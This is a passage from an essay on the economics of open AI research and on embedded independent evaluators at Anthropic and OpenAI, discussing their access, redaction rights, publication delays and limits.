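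Benchmarks are another good use of a small budget. One of the Laude Institute's Slingshot teams built a test that Amodei mentioned when Anthropic launched Claude 4. The institute also promotes a benchmark of how well AI uses a computer's command line, where users type instructions to the machine. Developers try to score well on respected tests, so a small group can influence what billion-dollar models learn to do. Konwinski hopes that open researchers will come to control the benchmarks. But companies can also use a good test to improve their products without paying for it or publishing anything in return.

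Keeping fully open models close to the frontier would be much more expensive. Ai2's final run for Olmo 3 32B cost $2 million. If frontier costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a run costing the same fraction of a leading model's would cost $7 million after one year, $25 million after two and $86 million after three. By the third year, that run alone would exceed the $30 million a year that Ai2's grant provides. Ai2 could still make better models each year with cheaper chips and better methods, but it would fall further behind the leaders in compute.

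This small field also depends on very few organisations. Lambert lists seven important fully open releases for research between July 2022 and November 2025, and Ai2 made four of them. Nobody else has shown that they can regularly produce such capable models with all of their data and code, so there might be no replacement if Ai2 lost its funding or its main staff. A second institute of similar size would cost governments little compared with the European chip fund, and the two could check each other's results.

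Research outside the large companies can continue, and even do well, wherever small models or released weights are enough. Outside researchers already can't study how to train the strongest models. They need the companies' permission to examine how those models behave before release or what safety measures a company really uses.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic gave such permission in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove narrow pieces of information. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an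 agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommended outside auditing in 2024 because they expected universities to become less able to examine the largest models. They stressed the value of people who do not depend on the company being audited, and cited a researcher who reportedly lost a job at Google over a critical paper on large language models. An embedded evaluator has a different employer, and so can publish unwelcome findings at less personal risk. But that employer still needs the company's goodwill if it wants to be invited back.

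Through this access, METR's November assessment gave outsiders evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody could have measured from the finished product. Evaluators inside a company can also study models before release, interview staff and check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Outsiders could not do most of this even if the company published the full weights.

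How much the public learns depends on the limits on what evaluators can publish. A redaction may protect a trade secret or hide the detail that makes a finding serious, and readers can't tell which. Companies could reduce this problem by letting evaluators state how many passages they had to remove, what each was about, and whether the omissions affect their conclusions. Delays also matter, because AI changes quickly. If OpenAI asked for a three-month delay and the evaluator agreed, people might not read about a model's dangers until an open-weight model was about as capable. A fixed maximum delay, with an exception for urgent risks, would prevent that.

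An agreement can restrict research from the start by limiting what an evaluator may study. It might allow tests of whether a model deceives its users but not research into where its training data came from. None of OpenAI's four partners is a university, and METR works at both companies, so a small group of specialists now decides which questions to ask about two of the world's most powerful developers. Publishing the agreements would at least let others see which questions they don't cover.

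Embedded evaluators also cannot replace the other functions of open research. They don't train large numbers of students, and they can't give outsiders the methods and data needed to build a competing model. Other scientists may read their results but usually cannot repeat the tests, because the model and its records stay inside the company. A university group that doubts one of METR's findings about Claude would need its own access to check it.
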